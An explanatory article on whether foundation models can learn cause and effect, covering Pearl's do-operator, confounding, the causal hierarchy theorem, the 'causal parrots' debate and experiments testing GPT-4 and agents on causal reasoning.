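# Causal understanding in foundation models, and when their predictions can guide action

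## Predicting from observation and predicting the effect of an action

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, usually by predicting that data piece by piece, and then adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are foundation models, and so are many systems that generate images and video. Most of their training data is a record of what people did, wrote or filmed. People now use the models' output to decide which treatment to try, what price to set or which line of code to change. Some models also act as agents, running commands or buying things on a user's behalf.

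A model that has learned which events occur together can forecast well as long as nobody intervenes. Acting on a forecast is an intervention, and it may change the pattern on which the forecast was based. Researchers disagree about how much this limits foundation models. Some argue that no amount of passively collected data can teach cause and effect. Others think that text already contains enough information about causes and that larger models learn it. Still others hold that a model has to act and observe the results, or that it needs a different architecture. The debate draws on a small set of ideas from statistics, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to put into mathematical form.

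### Seeing and doing

Suppose Ana keeps a diary of whether she wore shorts and whether she bought ice cream. Write X = 1 for a day with shorts and X = 0 for a day without, and Y = 1 for a day with ice cream. Two quantities look alike:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the share of ice cream days among the days on which Ana happened to wear shorts.

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the share of days on which she would buy ice cream if somebody made her wear shorts every day.

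The do-operator, do(X = x), is Pearl's notation for an intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside rather than observing it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain that conditioning on a variable only narrows attention to the cases that already have the value of interest, whereas intervening changes the system, and other variables may change as a result.

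Now add the weather. The sun (Z) shines on half of all days. Ana wears shorts with probability 0.8 when it shines and 0.1 when it does not. She buys ice cream with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.25 otherwise, whatever she is wearing. Over 2,000 typical days her diary would look like this:

| Weather | Clothing | Days | Days with ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Shorts | 800 | 720 |
| Sun | No shorts | 200 | 180 |
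| No sun | Shorts | 100 | 25 |
| No sun | No shorts | 900 | 225 |

Ana wore shorts on 900 days and bought ice cream on 745 of them, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is about 0.83. On the other 1,100 days she bought it 405 times, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) is about 0.37. Her clothing is therefore a useful predictor. Guessing "ice cream" when she wears shorts and "none" otherwise is right on 72% of days, while the best guess without seeing her clothes, "ice cream" every day, is right on 57.5%.

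An ice cream seller who notices the gap of 46 percentage points might pay Ana to wear shorts every day. The sun would still shine on 1,000 of the 2,000 days. She would buy ice cream on 900 of those and on 250 of the rest, 1,150 in all, or 0.575. If the seller banned shorts instead, the same sum would apply and the answer would again be 0.575. The treatment effect, meaning the difference in outcome between taking an action and not taking it, is

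P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.575 − 0.575 = 0.

The sun is a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The seller based a worthless plan on the same numbers that had produced a good forecast.

Confounding can also reverse the apparent sign of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs a population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The drug kills everyone who lacks a natural resistance to the disease, but doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have in this population. Most patients who take the drug are therefore resistant.

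### Graphs, equations and the ladder of causation

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Ana's is X ← Z → Y, with one arrow from sun to shorts and another from sun to ice cream. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions are mostly in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow, as between shorts and ice cream, assumes that neither directly affects the other, while drawing one only allows for a possible effect, of whatever strength the data support.

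A structural causal model adds an equation for how each variable comes about from its causes and chance. For Ana:

Z := U<sub>Z</sub>

X := f<sub>X</sub>(Z, U<sub>X</sub>)

Y := f<sub>Y</sub>(Z, U<sub>Y</sub>)

The U terms stand for everything outside the model, such as how hungry Ana is or whether her shorts are in the wash, and they have a probability distribution. The sign := marks an assignment, which runs one way, from cause to effect. If a formula for a symptom in terms of a disease could be rearranged like an ordinary equation, it would wrongly imply that treating the symptom cures the disease.

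The equations let us define an intervention exactly, as a change in which do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X with X := 1 and leaves the others alone. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X. In Ana's case, nothing then connects shorts to ice cream, so the seller's plan fails.

The definition assumes that the action changes X and affects everything else only through X. Handing out shorts together with an ice cream voucher is therefore not do(X = 1). The definition also assumes that "setting X" refers to a definite action. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, cite the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic case where it does not. Diet, surgery and illness can all reduce a person's weight, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on the heart.

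Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions about such a system into three levels. Association, or seeing, concerns quantities like P(y | x). Intervention, or doing, concerns P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals, or imagining, concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses aspirin to illustrate the first two levels. "How often do I take an aspirin when I have a headache?" is a question about association, and "If I take an aspirin now, will my headache subside?" is about intervention. Once the headache has gone, asking whether it would have gone without the pill is a counterfactual question.

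Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues give an example that distinguishes them. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But in the counterfactual where you called tails on that same toss, you would have won $10,000.

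Ana's equations give a similar contrast. If she wore shorts and bought ice cream one day, we can ask whether she would have bought it in trousers. To answer, we keep that day's weather and her hunger the same and change only her clothes. X does not appear in the equation for Y, so she still buys ice cream with probability 1. Under an intervention, the probability is 0.575. The counterfactual uses what the diary revealed about that day, while the intervention averages over all days. Counterfactuals are also harder to establish. Even a perfect experiment shows each person under only one treatment, so we have to assume how the two outcomes are related in the same person. In general, knowledge of one level does not settle questions on the level above. This theorem is important to the case against passive training.

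### When data determine an effect

The seller has data but no equations. An effect is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In Pearl's formal definition, this means that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also agree on the effect.

Ana's diary can't identify the effect of shorts on ice cream purchases if she records her clothes and ice cream but not the weather. In the true model, sunny weather leads her both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream. In a rival model, she picks shorts at random on 45% of days, and wearing them gives her a craving, so she buys ice cream with probability 0.83 in shorts and 0.37 otherwise. Paying her to wear shorts would have no effect on her purchases in the true model, but in the rival model it would raise the probability that she buys ice cream by 46 percentage points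 compared with banning shorts. Both models predict the same pattern of diary entries, so a longer diary would estimate 0.83 and 0.37 more precisely without helping the seller tell which model is true.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Suppose Ana tosses a coin each morning to choose between shorts and trousers. The coin now determines what she wears instead of the sun, so shorts days and trouser days are equally likely to be sunny. The ordinary conditional probabilities then equal the interventional ones, and she buys ice cream on 57.5% of days in either outfit. This works even if nobody has measured the sunshine or considered that it might matter.

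Without an experiment, the seller can still succeed if the diary does include the weather. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the formula from the altered graph. Forcing Ana into shorts changes neither how often the sun shines nor how she responds to a given combination of weather and clothes. It does make clothes and weather independent of each other. It follows that

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

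This is the adjustment formula. The conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x) is the same sum with P(Z = z | X = x) as the last factor. In this example, seeing and doing therefore differ only in how the weather is weighted. Of Ana's shorts days, 89% are sunny, so the conditional probability is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.25 × 0.11 = 0.83. Of all days, 50% are sunny, so the adjustment formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575. The method needs some shorts days without sun and some sunny days without shorts. If Ana never wore shorts on cloudy days, we couldn't estimate the 0.25 from her diary.

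Deciding what to adjust for requires causal knowledge too. Under the backdoor criterion, a set of variables is sufficient if it contains no effects of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment removes part of the effect under study. If blood pressure were instead a reason for prescribing the drug, the arrow between them would point the other way, and adjusting for blood pressure would be right.

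The important confounder is often missing from the data. In an example from Wang and colleagues, motivated people are more likely to enrol in job training and more likely to find work even without it, but motivation is hard to record. For years the tobacco industry explained the link between smoking and lung cancer by an unobserved gene that caused both the craving and the disease. If such a gene may exist, the effect of smoking on cancer cannot be identified from data on smoking and cancer alone. Researchers can identify it if they also measure tar in the lungs, and if they can assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the gene has no direct influence on tar. Designs like this let researchers learn more from passive data, but each relies on an assumption from outside the data. Pearl writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that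 observational studies cannot test.

### What a foundation model sees in training

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. A language model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550-billion-parameter language model, describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens, with web pages as the largest component. The model estimates a conditional probability, that of the next token given the ones before it. Its predictions don't affect the text. The text may describe experiments, but the data are still observational for the model because it doesn't set any of the variables itself.

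In fine-tuning, the next stage, the model imitates examples of good responses. For agents, these examples are trajectories, which are records of actions and their results. To teach Nemotron to use a computer terminal, NVIDIA had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, work in a live terminal, and collected about 370,000 conversations. The results in those records are real, but they follow from commands that DeepSeek-V3.2 issued, not Nemotron. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that a model trained by imitation never observes what happens after an action the expert did not take. Once it departs from what the expert did, it meets situations that the examples do not cover, and its errors build up.

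The model learns from its own attempts only in reinforcement learning. It tries a task, receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *ZeroHero* (2026), for example, trains an agent of at most 50 million parameters first to imitate a larger model's successful trajectories, then to act in the same environment and learn from the rewards. Reinforcement learning resembles Ana's coin because the model picks each action from the text in front of it plus some random sampling, so no hidden factor outside that text can affect both the action and its result.

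Training methods differ in what they count as the result of an action. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. Its developers avoided the common alternative, a second model trained to score responses, because noise in those scores could swamp the signal. With a learned scorer, the consequence of an action is a judgement about it. NVIDIA's pipeline also includes a stage in which more than ten specialised teacher models give token-by-token guidance on text the student model wrote, so the feedback there is again a judgement.

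A model that has spent a long time in these later stages running commands and receiving scores for what happened has learned from more than observation. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning under intervention. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a claim common in the causal literature, that virtually all current large language models learn exclusively from observational data and are therefore confined to association. This is a fair description of pretraining only. It is less clear how much the later stages add, since NVIDIA's reinforcement learning covers reasoning, code, chat, safety and agent tasks, none of which lets a model change an interest rate or give a patient a drug.

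### Four meanings of causal understanding

The same paper attributes any causal reasoning in such models to regularities in the training data rather than to "genuine causal understanding". That phrase covers at least four abilities, so it is not obvious what would qualify.

A model may know causal facts, for instance that hot weather increases ice cream sales and wearing shorts does not. It may be able to reason from stated causal premises, calculating the answer of 0.575 from Ana's graph and probabilities, or from the same structure with invented words in place of sun and shorts. It may represent the process that generated its data, with an internal state that tracks whether it is sunny and separately influences its predictions about clothes and about purchases. Or it may choose actions that work, for instance by spending nothing on shorts when it runs an ice cream business.

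Each of these abilities needs its own test, and success on one is not evidence for the others. A student can recite that correlation is not causation and still misapply the adjustment formula. A model can apply the formula correctly to a graph with an arrow pointing the wrong way. An agent that hands out shorts for a month and bans them for a month will learn that neither raises sales, and it can do so by comparing average sales for the two months, without representing the weather.

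Learning to predict consequences may also fail to make a model better at acting. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested this in midtraining, a stage that some developers now insert between pretraining and fine-tuning. Part of their data consisted of agent trajectories, in which an agent's actions alternate with the computer's responses. They trained one copy of a model to predict only the actions, and another to predict the responses as well. The second copy was therefore also trained as a world model, a model of how a situation changes, including in response to actions. After identical fine-tuning, the copy trained only on actions solved 37.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, while the other solved 27.5%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that long, noisy outputs such as test logs took up capacity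 that the model needed for its own actions. They made the comparison once, with an early version of their recipe, so it is weak evidence against world models as such. Still, choosing between the two copies only by how well they predicted the computer's responses would probably have meant choosing the one that solved fewer problems.

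## The case that training on passive data cannot teach cause and effect

Picture a panel with two lamps, X and Y. Every minute a device inside it tosses a fair coin. After heads both lamps are on for that minute, and after tails both are off. An engineer who may watch the panel but not touch it could explain the pattern with either of two wiring plans, where U is the coin:

Copying: X := U, Y := X. The coin controls lamp X, and a light sensor on X switches Y.

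Shared: X := U, Y := U. The coin controls each lamp through its own wire.

Now suppose someone holds lamp X on, an intervention written do(X = 1). If Y is wired to copy X, Y comes on every time, but if both lamps are wired to the coin, Y still follows the coin.

| | Copying | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on, nobody interfering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both lamps off, nobody interfering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
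| Y on while somebody holds X on | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither a longer record nor a larger neural network would help anyone choose between the columns. A small network can already learn the top two rows perfectly, so a larger one would have no prediction error left to reduce.

The record narrows the answer a little. In half of all minutes, X and Y are both on already, so holding X on changes nothing. The record doesn't show what Y would do in the other half if X were held on. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, and the two wiring plans give those two extremes. For any pair of yes-or-no variables, the same reasoning limits the treatment effect to a range exactly 100 percentage points wide, which always includes zero. If Ana's diary leaves out the weather, putting her in shorts instead of trousers could change how often she buys ice cream by anything from −28 to +72 percentage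 points.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the lamps are the normal case. In their causal hierarchy theorem, a higher level of the ladder collapses to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that has the same variables and agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher. If intervention collapsed to association, passive data would settle every question about what actions do. They proved that the levels almost never collapse, in the sense that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability 0 of being one of them.

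The copying panel is one of the exceptions that "almost never" allows. Once an experiment has shown that Y follows X every time, we know what Y would have done in any particular minute, so interventions settle all the counterfactuals. Such exceptions exist only for the step from intervention to counterfactual, so they don't help a passive learner, which has only observations. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every structural causal model, another one generates the same observational data but implies different results for interventions.

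The proof constructs the rival model in one of two ways. If some variable in the true model affects another, the rival has a single hidden cause that sets all of them, like the shared wiring. If no variable affects any other, the rival contains an effect that leaves no trace in the data. Suppose that in the true model a treatment has no effect, and each patient has a 50% chance of being treated and, independently, a 50% chance of recovering. In the rival, two hidden coin flips determine who is treated and who recovers. Patients whose first flip is heads recover with or without treatment, and doctors treat patients whose two flips match. The treatment would also cure patients whose flips are tails and then heads, but they never receive it because their flips don't match. Treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in both models. Treating everyone would leave recovery at 50% in the true model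 but raise it to 75% in the rival.

Recording more variables does not necessarily help either. Suppose a yes-or-no rumour passes from Xavier to Zoe to Yusuf, with a 10% chance of garbling at each step, and Xavier was equally likely to start with "yes" or "no". The same kind of rumour travelling from Yusuf to Zoe to Xavier would produce exactly the same statistics about what the three of them believed. But if somebody makes Xavier believe "yes", the probability that Yusuf ends up believing it is 0.82 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The example is adapted from the same paper, which also points out that neither computing power nor more data can take a system to a higher level if it can only represent questions at a lower one.

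In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard reach a similar conclusion without relying on probabilities over models. They prove that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of structural causal models, meaning one that is negligibly small in the topological sense. They also conclude that observational data cannot verify the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion.

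Pearl had come to the same view by a different route, as an intuition that the theorem later proved. In a 2018 passage quoted by Bareinboim and colleagues, Pearl recalled once believing that "probabilities could express every aspect of human knowledge, even causality", before realising that they cannot. *The Book of Why*, which Pearl published with Dana Mackenzie that year, puts the learning machines of the time on the lowest rung of the ladder.

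### From the theorem to trained models

A theorem about what can be determined from data is not enough to predict that a trained model will go wrong in practice. In 2022, AI safety researchers put forward an argument meant to supply the missing steps.

The case starts from the pretraining objective, which is to minimise average error on a fixed dataset. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Any correlation that lowers the average error is worth using, whatever produced it. If the data recorded every cause, a model might reach almost zero error by learning the true mechanism. Real data leave out some causes, and the best available substitutes are their correlates. If the data omit the weather, the forecast that minimises error on days when Ana wears shorts is 0.83, so training pushes the model towards 0.83.

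Next, people use the model in conditions that differ from those it was trained in, which is called distribution shift. If Ana moves to a town with sun on only 10% of days and keeps her habits, she will buy ice cream on 56% of her shorts days, so a forecast of 0.83 is now much too high. This failure is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a correlate of an outcome as if it were a cause, so its predictions fail when the correlation breaks.

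The last step in the argument is that acting on a model's predictions can change the relationships the model learned. Somebody who uses the forecast to decide whether to hand out shorts breaks the link between shorts and sun, even in a familiar town. Similarly, if a bank charges high interest to applicants whom a model rates as risky, the interest makes them more likely to default, for a reason that may be absent from the model's training data. In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors mostly treated resistant patients, so a model trained on the records would learn that a prescription is a good sign. If the model writes the prescriptions itself, a prescription no longer indicates that the patient is resistant.

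More varied data does not fix this unless the model's input indicates which town each entry comes from. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of days from the cloudy town and from one where the sun shines 90% of the time, and everyone behaves as Ana does. On shorts days, the right forecast is 0.56 in the cloudy town and 0.89 in the sunny one. The pooled data give 0.83, the single number that minimises average error. A model trained on them therefore overestimates by 27 percentage points in the cloudy town, even though its training data include that town. More days from both towns would only make the estimate of 0.83 more precise.

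Some statements of the argument contain a slip at this point. They write the model's prediction as

Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) P(Z = z),

which is the adjustment formula, whereas the conditional probability needs P(Z = z | X = 1) as its last factor. The slip is awkward, because a model that really predicted with the adjustment formula would not be confused at all. The argument survives the correction, though, and comes out somewhat stronger. If the sun shines on a share s of days, Bayes' rule gives

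P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.1(1 − s)),

so the forecast still depends on the climate. It also depends on why Ana wears shorts. Paying her to wear them every day replaces both 0.8 and 0.1 with 1, and the probability of ice cream on a shorts day falls from 0.83 to 0.575 under the same sky. The uncorrected formula suggests that matching the sunshine of the training data would be enough, and it would not be.

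The claim about varied data seems the weakest part of the argument when the model is a language model. A language model can use the preceding text, so after a few months of the cloudy town's diary it could infer the climate from how rarely anyone buys ice cream. Varied data and a long context can therefore correct the forecasts, but correct forecasts still don't give the effect of wearing shorts. A model with perfect forecasts for the cloudy town would predict ice cream with probability 0.56 on shorts days and 0.27 on other days, a gap of 29 percentage points, even though the true effect is zero.

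The proponents' conclusion depends on four assumptions they list: the training data contain misleading correlations, large-scale pretraining picks them up, deployment brings changes too sudden for further training to keep pace with, and fine-tuning cannot correct the result. They expect the first three to hold to some degree and consider the fourth the most important and least certain. If fine-tuning also minimises average error on passive data, it may only lead the model to rely on different correlations. When the model's own action causes the change, the damage may be done before anyone retrains it. However, a pretrained network may already represent the right features but give them too little weight, in which case a small amount of well-chosen data could be enough to correct this.

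*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* considers a model that judges whether product reviews are positive. If most of the training reviews labelled "Amazon" are positive, the model may learn to treat the label itself as a sign of a positive review, and then fail when reviews from that source turn negative. The paper proposes a remedy that assumes a structural causal model of how such data arise, and it derives conditions under which fine-tuning can separate stable features from those that shift. The remedy therefore relies partly on a causal assumption that the developers put in, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

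Part of the 2022 argument is out of date because it depended on the assumption that models would be adjusted only lightly after pretraining. Developers now add long stages of reinforcement learning.

### Where the theorem stops

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general impossibility. It applies to a learner with observational data and no assumptions, and much of the field studies which assumptions are enough. A common one is faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only because of how the causal graph is connected, never because two effects happen to cancel exactly. Suppose that rain and the setting of a lawn sprinkler are independent of each other, and that both correlate with wet grass. Given faithfulness and no causal loops, wet grass causes neither. We can therefore predict the result of an intervention from purely observational data: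 hosing the lawn will not bring rain.

A neural network also has assumptions of a sort, since its architecture and training procedure favour some explanations over others. The theorem shows that the data do not determine which of the rival models is right, but a learner may still choose correctly. Human scientists face the same ambiguity whenever they cannot experiment, and they often guess well. But one correct guess does not guarantee that the next will be correct, and it is hard to say which causal assumptions, if any, a trained network makes.

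The larger gap is that the theorem relates observations of some variables to interventions on those same variables, and the variables a language model observes are words. Read literally, the result is that a large body of text does not determine how an author would have continued if somebody had changed a word halfway through. This limit may matter for agents, which add their own words to the text they continue, but it does not settle whether a model can learn that smoking causes cancer. A trial report is a passive observation for the model that reads it, but it contains the result of an intervention on patients. Bareinboim and colleagues summarise their theorem by saying that answering a question on one level takes knowledge from that level or a higher one, and text contains a great deal of such knowledge.

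### Causal parrots

Some researchers who doubt that language models understand causes accept this point and base their argument on it. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, note that the theorem seems to refute the idea that scale is enough, but describe a "loop hole" in which the causal assumptions it requires may be in the training data. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, illustrate this with altitude and temperature. One can infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements on many mountains, with suitable assumptions about the noise, or read it on Wikipedia.

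They formalise the difference with what they call a meta structural causal model. M<sub>2</sub> is meta with respect to M<sub>1</sub> if merely observing M<sub>2</sub> answers questions about interventions in M<sub>1</sub>. Their example starts from a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes per head. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide whether a country is rich, whether it likes chocolate and whether it supports research. Rich countries that like chocolate eat a lot of it, and rich countries that support research win many prizes. A quarter of all countries win many prizes, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. If every country were made to eat more chocolate, a quarter would still win many prizes.

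M<sub>1</sub> is this model of countries. M<sub>2</sub> has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of M<sub>1</sub> written as a table of which variable affects which. The table shows no arrow from chocolate to prizes, so a reader can conclude that the answer is a quarter. Encyclopedia articles and textbooks correspond to M<sub>2</sub>. Learning which words follow which in these texts is learning associations, but the texts are about interventions. This is consistent with the theorem, because the people who wrote the texts put the causal knowledge into the data.

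Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. On this view, the model is a "causal parrot" that recites causal knowledge without having any of its own. This would also explain models' wrong answers, since the web contains false causal claims along with true ones.

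Proving the conjecture would require finding the source of the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the answers that minimise training error, and showing that models give those answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, so their experiments address only the third. They questioned the language models GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, and later GPT-4. Some questions asked for conclusions from stated premises, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten variables. Others described physical scenes, such as a ball rolling off a table. They also tested whether models could recall known causal graphs by asking about pairs of variables from the corresponding datasets, and examined the models' numerical representations of facts from a knowledge base.

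The older models were erratic in ways that fit the view of them as parrots. In the 2022 experiments, Willig and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the graph GPT-3 gave for age, nutrition, health and mobility. GPT-3 also said that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but it answered correctly when the prompt mentioned that most people say the metal is heavier. That hint contains no information about weight, though it resembles the way people introduce a trick question.

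Other results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Zečević and colleagues included chains built from invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and GPT-4 answered all six of these correctly without worked examples. Its training data cannot have included facts about what a Quab causes. GPT-4 might have learned the general pattern that causes chain together, but then it was applying a rule to new material, which "reciting" does not describe well. Widening the conjecture to count general rules among the recited facts would make it much harder to refute, and it would then exclude much less of what people mean by causal reasoning.

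Pearl's remarks have moved in a similar direction. Willig and colleagues quote a comment from around 2022 that foundation models are "castles in the air" without any foundations. Pearl softened his criticism of language models somewhat in 2023, and in 2026 described them as summarising world models that people have made. On that description, a model's answers depend on what people have already worked out and published. It can explain that wearing shorts does not increase ice cream sales. But if nobody has studied a drug's effect on a particular group of patients and the model has only their records to go on, it is in the same position as the engineer watching the lamps.

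## The case that text and scale are enough

Suppose the ice cream seller writes daily reports on the shorts scheme and posts them online next to Ana's diary. Diary entries start "Ana chose shorts today", and she bought ice cream on 83% of those days. The seller's reports start "We paid Ana to wear shorts today", and she bought ice cream on 57.5% of those days. If a language model trained to predict both texts forecasts 0.83 after either opening, its prediction error on the seller's reports is higher than it needs to be, by an average of a quarter of a bit per report, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Training reduces this error by moving the forecast after the seller's opening towards 0.575, which is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), so the model learns the result of an intervention just by learning to predict text.

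The web is full of trial reports, repair manuals and arguments about what would have happened if somebody had braked sooner. Many people who expect text and scale to be enough argue, in some form, that predicting such text well takes causal knowledge and that larger models predict it better. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) applies the argument to scientific writing, where a sentence about what happens when someone sets a variable to a fixed value is a claim about an intervention. People also learn about causes from what others tell them. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as direct experience, and hardly anyone has checked for themselves that smoking causes cancer.

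Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. He also argued that a model trained this way might surpass the people it learned from.

The argument holds only if most causal claims in the training text are true. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found that correct causal relations appear about 12 times as often as incorrect ones in Dolma and ROOTS, two large collections of training text. Models also answered more accurately about relations that appeared more often in the text. This fits the idea that models learn causes from text, but it would also be expected if they mostly recall what they have read.

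### Pearl's firing squad

Pearl's test for a machine was to tell it a simple story and ask causal questions about it. In one story, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two soldiers fire. Either shot alone would kill the prisoner. The machine is asked whether the prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had held fire. He would not, because the second soldier would still have shot. Pearl had expected systems trained only on observations to fail at such questions.

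In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl gave an "A+" to the final answer ChatGPT reached after some prompting. He said he had to reconsider the proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. The proof did not account for the possibility that the data might be text, and "text may contain information on levels two and three" of the ladder of causation, which cover interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl compared this to learning from teachers who had never done an experiment and had themselves learned from books.

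Pearl still denied that ChatGPT has a causal model, meaning a structure into which it can fit new knowledge. He expected that it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad. He gave reinforcement learning a little more credit, placing it at "level one and three-fourths", because a chess program learns from its own moves. But without a causal model, the program can't work out the effect of a move it has never tried or of two interventions combined. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 2026 interview with Harris (2026), Pearl still held that more data and computing power alone will not produce causal reasoning.

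The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, points out that causal relations may be unobservable, but the word "cause" is as visible in the training data as the word "red". A system that learns only associations can therefore learn which counterfactual sentences tend to follow a story about a firing squad. Tiehen expects language models to pass Pearl's test eventually, but he considers this a flaw in the test, because such a system depends on human minds that act, imagine alternatives and write about them. He seems right about where the knowledge comes from, but that is not a strong reason to distrust the answers, since most of what a doctor knows about drugs also comes from other people's experiments.

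### Early evidence from GPT-4

One way to test Pearl's prediction about inoculations is to keep a story's causal structure and change everything else. Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan did something close to this in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), which Kıcıman and Sharma discussed on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast. In one of their stories, Alice catches a ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Her catch was sufficient to protect the window, even if the wall had collapsed, but it wasn't necessary because the wall would have stopped the ball. GPT-4 judged such cases correctly about 86% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did poorly. These stories are common in textbooks, so the researchers wrote new ones set in a laboratory, where someone might drop a test tube, and GPT-4 again did well. This is evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could not carry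 a causal structure over to a new story.

In other tasks, the models had to decide which of two variables affects the other, such as altitude and temperature, or produce a whole causal graph. They beat the best algorithms that work from measurements, but Kıcıman stressed that the models and the algorithms were doing different tasks, since a language model can draw on what people have written about the variables. Telling the model that it was an expert in causal reasoning raised its accuracy by five percentage points.

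The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the benchmark datasets. As another check for memorisation, they deleted words from questions. Deleting a key word, but not an unimportant one, should confuse a model that is using the question's content. They still could not tell how likely a model was to have memorised any particular causal fact. Memorisation was partly what they wanted to measure with the questions about pairs of variables, which tested knowledge the model had picked up from text.

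Kıcıman and Sharma therefore recommended language models as assistants in causal analysis. A model can draft a causal graph for an expert to correct, or suggest the direction of an arrow when it can't be determined from the data. It can also propose negative controls, which are variables known to have no effect on the outcome, and for which a sound analysis should therefore estimate an effect of zero. Kıcıman doubted that a model could name the causes of a phenomenon nobody had studied. That doubt concerns the training data more than the model, so it remains relevant even though GPT-4 has long been superseded.

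### Learning to experiment by reading

A model could go beyond what people have written if text had taught it how to find things out. For example, an engineer who has only read about other people testing lamp panels might be able to test one when first allowed to touch it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading could be enough preparation for this.

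Their formal argument concerns an agent that can set any of n variables in an unfamiliar system. It has learned by imitating an expert who always sets each variable in turn, watches what happens, and then uses the results to reach a goal:

do(X<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>), …, do(X<sub>n</sub> = x<sub>n</sub>), then the best actions for the goal.

The experimenting phase is easy to copy because the routine is the same whatever the system's causal structure. By the end of it, the agent has seen the results of its own interventions on the new system, so the theorem about observational data no longer limits it. The agent still has to turn those results into a good action, but the expert's demonstrations contain many examples of that step, and a passive learner can in principle learn it from them.

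To see whether a network would do so in practice, Lampinen and colleagues built a task with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph with new effect strengths and noise. The agent could run five experiments, each setting one variable to 4 or −4, and was then told which variable to maximize. It was trained only to imitate the expert's actions. In all 1,277 graph shapes used for training, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although common causes could make them correlate. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D, so an agent that had learned to ignore D when E was the target would have failed.

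The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules can also score well on such a task, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four rules. One repeated whichever experiment had given the highest value of E. Another picked the experiment that had changed E most, and reversed its sign if E had fallen. The other two picked the variable with the steepest regression slope against E, one controlling for the other variables and one not. The agent's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched those of any rule.

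This success depended on both experimentation and varied training data. The agent did much worse when it could only watch each new system, in both training and testing, instead of experimenting on it. It also coped less well with the new link when it was trained on 428 graph shapes, and did badly when trained on 195.

In a harder game, objects differ in colour, shape and texture. The agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature. It can first change objects to test each one. Agents learned the game far better if they also had to predict short explanations during training, such as one saying that shape was the feature that mattered.

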